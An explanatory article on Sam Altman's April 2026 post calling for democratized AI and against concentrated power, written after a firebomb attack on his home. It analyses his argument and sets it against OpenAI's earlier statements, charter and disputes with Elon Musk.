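# Sam Altman's April 2026 call to democratize AI and keep power from a few companies

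## What led Sam Altman to write about power over AI in April 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 10 April 2026, hours after a man threw a firebomb at his home, he argued in a post on his personal blog that AI must be democratized and that power over it must not become too concentrated. The post came four days after OpenAI published a paper of economic proposals and a few days after the New Yorker ran a long profile about whether people can trust Altman with the power he may come to hold.

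Altman rose through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises young companies. He was in its first group of founders in 2005 and was its president from 2014 to 2019, as Livingston and Levy recalled when they interviewed him on their podcast. He co-founded OpenAI while he was president. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

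AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2023 statement defined it as systems "generally smarter than humans", while NDTV's June 2026 article *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* required only that AI manage most human cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such work. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* treated it as what OpenAI would attempt after AGI. An AI lab is a company or institute that develops the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones. Compute is the computing capacity a lab needs to train and run its models. Few organisations can pay for enough of it to build a leading model, which is one reason people worry about who will control AI.

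### The week of 6 April

OpenAI released its policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on Monday 6 April. Fortune covered it early the next morning in *OpenAI imagines a society with, you guessed it, super AI* (Nusca, 2026).

Ronan Farrow's New Yorker profile, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?" (title as given in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*), came out the same week. It drew on years of reporting and conversations with more than 100 people, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Many of its most critical details came from Altman himself, who told the journalists, for example, that his "vibes" did not match traditional thinking about AI safety. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* highlighted another theme of the profile, Altman's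 gift for persuading people that he is on their side. Readers of the profile would therefore have approached his conciliatory blog post that Friday with some suspicion.

Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, had just announced Mythos, a model that was good at finding security flaws in decades-old software. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone in Indianapolis fired 13 rounds at the house of a city councillor who had supported a data center project. The shooter left a note opposing data centers.

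*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the government's account of 10 April in an FBI special agent's sworn affidavit. At about 3:37 a.m. (Altman's post has 3:45), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Altman wrote that the bottle had bounced off the house, and the fire injured nobody. At about 5:00 a.m., according to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, some three miles away, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and found that he had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document against AI.

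Altman published his post that afternoon with a photograph of his family at the top. He explained that he normally kept his family private but hoped the picture might dissuade the next person from attacking the house.

The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported gunfire near Altman's home early on Sunday 12 April as an apparent second attack. Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. On Monday an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home. The blogger Zvi reproduced both reports in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and declined to guess at a motive until more was known. Altman had published his post two days before the shooting, so it cannot have been a response to it.

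### The criminal case

Moreno-Gama faces charges in two courts. On 13 April, federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law includes firebombs in its definition of firearms. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

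The state case is the more serious one. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). The charges carry 19 years to life.

The state court kept the suspect in custody from 14 April, Gold reported for CNN in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*. The suspect pleaded not guilty on 5 May, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. They wanted to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell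 (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing in Moreno-Gama's case for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a court decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Moreno-Gama had asked for the extra time. The court also heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being.

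### The suspect's motive and the profile

The best evidence of Moreno-Gama's motive is the document that police took from him, which Villalobos described as having three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, wrote of advocating that others do the same, and listed names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second was about the danger AI poses to humanity and had "our impending extinction" in its title. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

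Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Cites Mental Crisis in Altman Case* (2026) reported that Jenkins relies on these writings for her view that he meant to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI. The defence does not deny that he feared the technology. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said in May that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. She attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and denied that he had wanted to hurt anyone, having earlier called the case "a property crime, at best". By July she was speaking of acute psychosis. A person can be psychotic and sincerely afraid of extinction, so the two sides disagree less about his beliefs than about his intent and his state of mind. No court had ruled on either by July.

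Zvi added that, as he understood it, Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. None was an explicit call to violence, Moreno-Gama had no formal role in the group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Zvi thought it impossible to tell whether the group's rhetoric had influenced Moreno-Gama or he had gone there because he already held such views.

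In the post, Altman pointed to a different influence, an "incendiary" article about him. He wrote that someone had told him the day before the attack that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed this aside, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Strictly read, his remark is about risk and does not claim that the article caused the attack. Many readers took it as that claim, and The Decoder reported that Altman believed the two were connected.

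Little evidence connects the profile to the attack. Villalobos mentioned no article among the suspect's reasons, but the affidavit includes only the facts needed to show probable cause, so the omission doesn't show much. The dates are a stronger reason to doubt a connection. According to Maxwell, Moreno-Gama was in a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, and Platformer dates the profile to that same week, so he had probably planned the journey from Texas before he could have read it. The FBI's Matt Cobo also called the attack planned and targeted. The profile could still have hardened his resolve once he was in the city, but nobody has produced evidence that he read it.

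Zvi also doubted that the timing meant anything. He guessed that anxiety about Mythos was the more likely trigger, but that is equally unproven. He considered the profile fair and accurate as far as he could tell, while Kelly Sims, whom he quoted, dismissed it as "quarter-truths" from Altman's bitter competitors. Altman soon took back the word "incendiary", calling it a bad choice after a tough day.

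### Public opinion in spring 2026

Altman was right that people are anxious about AI. Platformer cited a recent survey in which AI was gaining importance for voters faster than any other issue. Majorities in the same survey thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would do people mostly harm. The column did not name the pollster or give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The wording matters because few voters have a settled idea of what superintelligence is, so a pollster's definition can change their answers considerably. The survey is good evidence that voters are uneasy about AI, but it doesn't reliably measure how uneasy they are.

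Platformer also cites a 2025 finding by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Job loss is a narrower worry than extinction and probably a more common one, and it is closer to the subject of OpenAI's policy paper than to anything in Moreno-Gama's document.

Zvi described Instagram commenters cheering on the attack for reasons unrelated to fears of extinction, and compared the mood with the response to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Comment sections attract the angriest people, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. Zvi also argued that political violence had become more common in America, against both Republicans and Democrats, and that AI could not explain all of the increase.

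Platformer argued that the heads of the AI labs had themselves done much to frighten the public. In 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, journalists did not invent the public's dislike of AI, and Altman's plea for calmer language is unconvincing because he had warned of AI's dangers for a decade. The objection is stronger against his complaint about words than against his plea to stop the violence, which Platformer's columnist endorsed without reservation.

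### What the post contains

The attack explains why Altman wrote on that Friday and why he wrote so personally, but not why he wrote about power. The Decoder noted that he had stated many of the post's views before, and the profile had raised the question of his own power before a large readership that week. The theme was also commercially useful. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story rested on fear and on the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature.

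Altman begins the three-part post with his beliefs. He calls it a moral obligation to work towards prosperity for everyone, expects almost unlimited demand for AI, and thinks the world should have a great deal of it. He grants that fear of AI is justified. He argues that safety takes more than aligning a model (making it behave as people intend), because society as a whole also has to prepare for new threats and a difficult economic transition. He also argues that AI must be democratized and that a few AI labs should not make the most consequential decisions. He ends this part by calling for adaptability, since no one yet understands what superintelligence will do. Zvi objected that Altman concedes only that not everything will go well, which leaves out the possibility of a disaster humanity could not recover from.

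The second part is about Altman himself. He was about to face a trial against Elon Musk, who had asked for his removal as chief executive. Altman writes that he is proud of refusing to give Musk the unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI. He says he is not proud of avoiding conflict, or of how he handled the dispute with OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed him in November 2023, days before he returned. He apologises to people he has hurt and accepts that OpenAI, now a major platform, has to behave more predictably than a startup.

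In the third part, he blames the feuds between AI companies on the lure of being the one to control AGI, which he likens to Tolkien's ring of power. He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. He writes that much of the criticism of the industry comes from sincere concern about very high stakes, and he welcomes good-faith debate. Meanwhile, he asks everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics so that there are "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

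## What did Altman argue about who should control AI?

Altman made his argument about power in two separate places in the April post. The claim itself is in the list of beliefs near the top: "AI has to be democratized; power cannot be too concentrated." Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News picked this sentence out almost at once, in a thread that the site frontpage mirrored. Altman added that control of the future belongs to all people and their institutions, and that people must decide on the new rules collectively. His reason for fearing concentrated power comes later, in the passage about the ring of power. Put together, the argument has four steps:

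1. AI will be more powerful than any earlier tool, and the world should have a great deal of it.
2. The wish to be the one who controls AGI makes people "do crazy things".
3. So nobody should have that control.
4. The way to prevent it is to share the technology widely, by empowering individuals and by keeping the democratic system in charge.

### The premises

TheWrap reported that Altman expects AI to extend what people can do further than any earlier tool has, and that he thinks it may bring the largest change to society in history. If he is right, it matters a great deal who controls it. Wong reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* that Altman also believes technological progress can make the future "unbelievably good". His argument depends partly on this optimism, because without it the simplest way to stop anyone from controlling AGI would be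 not to build it.

He presents the ring comparison as his personal takeaway from the last several years and as an explanation for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He wrote that the ring is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* joked that he wanted to share the ring, like "an AGI hula hoop", but nobody can share a wish to be the sole controller. Altman can hope that the wish becomes pointless, because once enough people have some control over AI, nobody can win sole control.

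The evidence for this step is thin. It is Altman's own reading of feuds he took part in, and his clearest example is Musk, who he says wanted unilateral control over OpenAI. Altman also offers another explanation for the same conflicts, writing that he knew from the start that the huge stakes would amplify personal disagreements between "well-meaning people". Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Removing the chance to control AI might calm people who are fighting over it, but would do little for people who honestly disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

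### Does it follow that nobody should have the ring?

If the wish to control AI does make people behave badly, that is a reason to distrust the competition for control, but it doesn't show that the winner would do harm. A lab could compete unfairly and then use its power well, or a government could end up in control without having sought it. Altman also needs a reason to fear someone holding such power.

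Five months later, in a September post on X, Altman warned that a single person or company in control of AI could use it to impose its own view of the world on everyone else, as Pace (2026) reported in *IA, l'allarme di Sam Altman*. This is a better argument than the ring comparison because it doesn't depend on power driving anyone mad. Even a kind and competent controller would be making decisions for people who had never agreed to it.

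*All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), written after its author discussed AGI with Altman, makes a similar point from American history. It argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses, and that a well-behaved AI model is likewise no substitute for the democratic process.

OpenAI also appealed to history in *Built for broad benefit*, a later plan for the company. It argued that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them more resilient, adaptable and free. This is too simple as a general law, because a country divided among warlords has widely shared power but little resilience or freedom. In the American example, institutions protect people because they can check one another, which requires more than having many power holders.

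With these reasons added, step 3 is plausible, but step 4 still needs more support. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring rather than share it, because nobody can use it safely. The equivalent for AI would be to stop developing AGI, which is roughly what PauseAI wants. Altman can reject that conclusion only because he holds, in step 1, that the world should have a great deal of AI. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction will reject step 1, and can then read the ring passage as an argument for a ban.

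Another alternative is for one trusted party to control AI, and Altman knows that people in his industry have considered it. He told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that labs use to train and run their models. Such a plan presumably appeals to people because it would stop careless rivals from building something nobody can control. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds to the danger, and ensuring that "no one has the ring" starts to look reckless.

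Altman partly conceded this in September. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that Altman named both losing control of AI and concentrated power as threats to progress. Altman wrote that avoiding both requires a narrow middle path, and that a single country or lab could end up with too much power. He described these dangers more clearly than he described the path between them.

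Timing is also a problem, because a few labs have the most capable models now and any sharing has to start with them. Windows on Theory compares this with bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes. It doubts that centralized means will lead to a decentralized future unless developers build the distribution of power into AI from the start. If it is right, a lab has to accept limits while it is still building AI, instead of gathering power first and promising to share it later.

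### Altman's place in his own argument

The ring passage does not exempt Altman. If the prospect of controlling AGI distorts people's judgement, it may distort his too. His assurance that OpenAI wants to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power" would then mean little without outside checks. The assurance is also modest, since a company could hold most of the power over AI without having all of it.

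PC Gamer asked why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratize AI. That objection goes too far, because democracies routinely let companies argue about the laws that will bind them, and OpenAI knows things about its models that legislators need to know. Altman doesn't address the harder issue of how much weight OpenAI's views should get relative to everyone else's.

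Altman is firmer in saying that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wholeheartedly agreed. Altman also accepts that laws and norms will change, and that OpenAI must work within the democratic process even when it is messy and slow. The columnist also argued that people who believe they can rein in AI companies by voting are much less likely to turn to violence.

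Two commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about what such statements accomplish. One thought it useful for powerful executives to say they shouldn't have too much personal power, even insincerely, because others can then hold them to it more easily. The other replied that Altman says these things so that people will trust him and not bother to create checks on his power. Neither could know his motives, and how OpenAI acts when legislators propose such checks is better evidence than either guess.

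### What the April principles add

The April post was personal, but sixteen days later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the whole company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He begins with a choice between a future where a few companies control superintelligence and hold the power, and one where people hold power in a decentralized way.

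The test in the principles is stricter than the ring argument in one respect. If four rival labs ran the world between them, none would have sole control, which would satisfy a literal reading of "no one has the ring" but plainly fail the test. The choice is too narrow in another respect, because it leaves out governments. A state that took over the leading labs, or used their models to watch its citizens, would concentrate power without leaving it to a handful of companies. Altman's September remark about a single country partly filled this gap.

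Altman lists democratization first, though he doesn't say that the order is a ranking. The principle is that everyone should have access to AI, and that key decisions about it should be made through democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" allows labs to make the most consequential decisions so long as others take part, whereas in the April post Altman thought it wrong for a few labs to make them.

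A company can widen access to AI without sharing decisions about it. OpenAI could give everyone a free account and still decide alone what its models will do, when to replace them and whom to ban. It could also submit to strict public control while selling its best model to only a few hundred customers. Whether access alone spreads power is a separate, largely empirical question, but Altman's own definition implies that access isn't enough.

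Under the principle of empowerment, Altman promises users broad latitude, but with a duty to minimise harm, including catastrophes, smaller local harms and corrosive effects on society. He says OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. This is a sensible policy for a company with a risky product, but it also lets OpenAI decide how much autonomy its users get.

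Under resilience, Altman argues that no lab can secure a good future alone. For example, if a model made it easier to create a new pathogen, society would need defences that work against any pathogen. In cybersecurity, he wants to use capable models quickly to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That comes close to accepting a pause under some conditions, though he doesn't say who could call one.

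In the document, Altman shifts the emphasis from building very advanced AI to who will have it. Some journalists saw this as a change of subject. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) called the document more political than OpenAI's 2018 charter, and TechRadar found it curious that Altman mentioned AGI only in passing and wrote about broad deployment instead. The abbreviation appears only twice, but Altman is still writing about very advanced AI, since he opens with a choice about who will control superintelligence.

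### When voters want less AI

The Decoder quotes Altman calling individual empowerment and democratic control "the two obvious ways" to keep anyone from having the ring. He writes as if the two support each other, and they often will. People with good tools can organise, check official claims and take part in politics, and a working democracy can stop a company from cutting off its critics.

Democratic control and abundant AI conflict when a majority wants less AI than some individuals do. This could happen. In April, Platformer noted that Maine was set to become the first state to temporarily ban building data centers, and cited a survey that found most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly. If voters act on that view, there will be less computing capacity, and AI will probably be more expensive or scarcer. The democratic system will stay in control, but the world will not get the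 huge amounts of AI that Altman thinks it deserves.

The April post is most naturally read as saying that voters should have the final say. Altman wants the democratic system to stay "in control", and he accepts that it will be slower than he would like. On that reading, a legislature may limit access to AI, much as it limits access to medicines. A defender of individual empowerment could answer that democracies also protect some freedoms from majorities, and that using a powerful tool for thinking and speaking should be one of them. Altman neither proposes a right of access that would bind a majority nor says that a majority may restrict access as it pleases.

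The conflict can also run the other way. Releasing a model's learned parameters, known as open weights, gives individuals a great deal of control because they can run and modify the model themselves. But once people have downloaded it, no parliament can recall it, so empowering individuals in this way leaves a country unable to reverse the release after a disaster.

In February 2025, Altman said he expected that OpenAI would need to give people more control over the technology than before, including by open-sourcing more, and that there would be trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The April 2026 principle on adaptability leans towards caution, as Altman says he can imagine periods in which "we have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

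He offers this as an example of how OpenAI's own positions might change, so "we" most naturally means the company. Yet a decision to withhold powerful AI from the public for safety is surely a key decision about AI, which under his first principle should be made through a democratic process. He doesn't connect the two passages. The only safeguard he attaches to the clause is a promise to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, which would let people learn of such a decision and protest but not refuse it.

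The clause implies that OpenAI may have to give up some shared power to get resilience, or the reverse. This also seems to conflict with the later claim in *Built for broad benefit* that widely shared power makes societies more resilient. The word "resilience" probably covers two things. Many independent centres of power make a society better at surviving a tyrant or a bad policy, but they may make it worse at surviving an engineered pathogen, because more people then have the means to create one. Altman needs both kinds, and a measure that improves one can damage the other.

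### Who decides, on what and with what force

"The democratic process" could mean a national legislature, a regulator, a court, a referendum or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. These would reach different decisions and represent different people. OpenAI is an American company with users around the world, and if control of the future belongs to all people, American voters hold only part of it. Giving Congress full control over American labs would meet Altman's demand that democracy outrank companies, but for a user in Kenya or Brazil, it would also give a single country too much power, which Altman warned about in September.

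Altman also doesn't say which decisions are "key". OpenAI constantly decides how large a model to train, when to release it, which requests it should refuse, what it costs and who gets it first. Nobody could put all of these to a vote, so a workable scheme needs a list of key decisions, or at least a test for identifying them. His reference to egalitarian principles doesn't provide either, because equality could mean an equal vote on the rules, equal access to the models or an equal share of the profits, and a policy that advanced one of these might not advance the others. His most specific request to lawmakers in the April post is for "new policy" to help people through a difficult economic transition, as Fortune (2026) noted.

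It is just as unclear whether public decisions would bind AI labs, as a law would, or only advise them, as a consultation would. Altman's statements since April support both readings. In September he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety, according to Revell, which suggests binding rules. That month he also wrote that the world deserves confidence that American AI companies will act responsibly and that every leading lab must keep this promise, as Pace reported. Unless a law backs that promise, keeping it is up to the companies.

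In August he described a looser approach than either. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he told the podcaster David Senra, adding that society and the model would evolve together. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) interpreted this to mean that social choices should steer AI. This resembles what the April principles call iterative deployment, in which OpenAI releases increasingly capable models so that society can understand and adjust to each one. The public gains influence this way because its complaints, habits and laws shape the next release. But this is much less than deep control, since OpenAI chooses what to release and when, and everyone else reacts.

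Some of this vagueness is forgivable, because Altman wrote the April post within hours of an attack on his home, and statements of principle are usually general. But he could still have named a body that could tell OpenAI to stop. He might object that it would be foolish to fix the details now, since by his own account no one yet understands what superintelligence will do, but uncertainty about outcomes is normally a reason to settle the procedure early. The people who draft a constitution, for example, don't know which disputes will arise in fifty years, so they write down who will resolve them and whose ruling is final.

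## How does the call compare with what Altman said before?

Altman was warning about concentrated power over AI before OpenAI existed, so the theme of his April post was old. But he and OpenAI have changed their minds several times about what to share. At first they wanted to share the technology itself, then its benefits instead, and later also access to it and decisions about it.

Altman has also used the word "democratic" to describe three different things: AI led by democratic countries, AI that everyone can use, and AI whose rules the public decides.

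### Wide use and a board of five

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of emails released through the lawsuit between the two men or published by OpenAI. A month later Altman proposed a mission to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that required, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

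Altman therefore began with a plan in which many people would use AI but only a few would control it. A small board can hold something in trust for everyone, but voters had not chosen these five people and could not have removed them.

Three days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Musk and Altman swapped drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". OpenAI (2015) used neither phrase in the final announcement, saying instead that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman returned to his earlier wording more than ten years later in the April principles, where he promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

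The announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", which was in the version released in 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release that day with the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The omission could be an editing accident, but the word was the only limit on the promise. OpenAI also dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

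OpenAI's founders announced that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They soon qualified this in private. In January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders a warning he had received that publishing everything might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, he wrote, and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

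OpenAI had already moved in this direction on an undated early web page, which gave its mission as building safe AGI and spreading "AGI's benefits" widely and evenly. The page probably dates from 2017, because it mentions 60 researchers and engineers, and Sutskever counted 55 staff in July of that year. The change was bigger than it looks, because people can benefit from a technology without using it, building it or having any say over it.

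### The fight over who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for compute and could raise the money only through a for-profit company. They then disagreed about who would run it. OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. It published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose documents that helped its case.

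Musk's own email of 13 September 2017 is a little milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, where he would end up with about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would ever give up control. A week later, in an email titled "Honest Thoughts", they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that he himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one.

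In a part of the same email addressed to Altman, they praised him as a real counterbalance to Musk and said he had "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore it. But they also wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement. They didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, noted that his stated reasons had changed, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

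The email supports Altman's boast in the April post that he refused to give Musk unilateral control. It is weaker evidence that he refused on principle, because he would also have refused if he had wanted to lead OpenAI himself. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after the email arrived and resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns.

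### What OpenAI promised in the 2018 Charter

OpenAI published its Charter after Musk left and before it created the for-profit company. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" allows some concentration and leaves OpenAI to judge how much. OpenAI also expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, which made Sutskever's private view official. The Charter gave neither voters nor governments a role in any decision.

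The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared that rival labs would race towards AGI without enough time for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would make AI development more concentrated, since two leading labs would become one joint effort. In 2018 OpenAI evidently thought safety justified this.

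Altman left the Charter's promise to join forces with a rival close to AGI out of the April principles. He said only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with other AGI developers before going further. He didn't withdraw the promise, however. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, listed it as surviving the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI therefore still has a commitment to join forces with a rival, while its chief executive argues for decentralized power, an argument a lab could use as a reason to keep competing.

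### Letting others decide, 2023

In its 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI added governance of AGI to the things it wanted "widely and fairly shared", alongside AGI's benefits and access to it. The company also predicted that democratized access would lead to decentralized power, an early form of the April post's central claim.

OpenAI was more specific in 2023 than Altman was in April 2026 about how outsiders might check a lab. It supported public consultation on major decisions and independent audits before labs released new systems. It wanted governments to have insight into the largest training runs, and thought the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. It also pointed to its internal checks, which were a cap on returns and a nonprofit that could override the for-profit company.

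Altman made the same case about himself in June 2023, when an interviewer at the Bloomberg Technology Summit asked whether the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman*. He said that no one person should have that trust, that he had no special voting shares, that "the board can fire me", and that the governance of AI belonged to humanity as a whole.

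Altman had offered the board's power to fire him as a reason not to worry about his own power. The board fired him five months later, but he returned within days, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recalled. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

### Democratic AI against authoritarian AI

In July 2024 Altman wrote a Washington Post opinion piece in which "democratic" mainly described countries. According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), he argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for tighter security at AI companies, far more data centers and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment,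 and new ways for the world to agree on norms.

Altman's fear was reasonable, since a dictatorship with the best AI could do enormous harm, and OpenAI had said much the same in 2023. But he described a danger that came from foreign governments, and he treated a few American companies as part of the solution. His tone on China had also changed since the Bloomberg summit a year earlier, where he said he suspected that cooperation on safety was possible.

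Altman combined two of the meanings in a May 2025 letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published with its plan for a new corporate structure. He used "democratic AI" to mean putting powerful tools in everyone's hands, releasing very capable open-source models, and giving users a lot of freedom, including some say over how ChatGPT behaves. He also wanted democratic AI to win "over authoritarian AI". In the letter, he gave the public no say over OpenAI itself except as customers.

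Altman also wrote in the letter that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought AI should be only in the hands of "a few trusted people". He didn't mention that he had once proposed a milder version of this idea himself, in which everyone would use AI but five trusted people would settle the hard cases.

He also explained in the letter why OpenAI would drop the cap on returns. He wrote that the cap made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. This addresses only part of OpenAI's earlier reasoning. In 2023 the company had said that the cap shared the benefits with society and kept OpenAI from being tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Having many competitors doesn't remove that temptation and may well increase it.

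After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who objected that the plan preserved the status quo, under which he said OpenAI had already failed to uphold the nonprofit's mission.

### Two explanations for openness

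OpenAI's founders promised openness in 2015. On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights. In an answer preserved by Willison, a software blogger, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had just made headlines with R1, a strong open-source model. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that in the same session Altman called R1 a very good model and expected OpenAI's lead to shrink. He may have changed his mind on the merits, but he announced it in the month when keeping models closed began to look like a commercial mistake.

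In February 2025 Altman gave a more principled reason, writing that without a trend towards individual empowerment, authoritarian governments might use AI for mass surveillance and control. He also expected OpenAI to open-source more, and hoped that by 2035 anyone would be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* called this naive, arguing that ideas meet resistance in political and economic institutions and that people can have great intellectual resources but still lack power.

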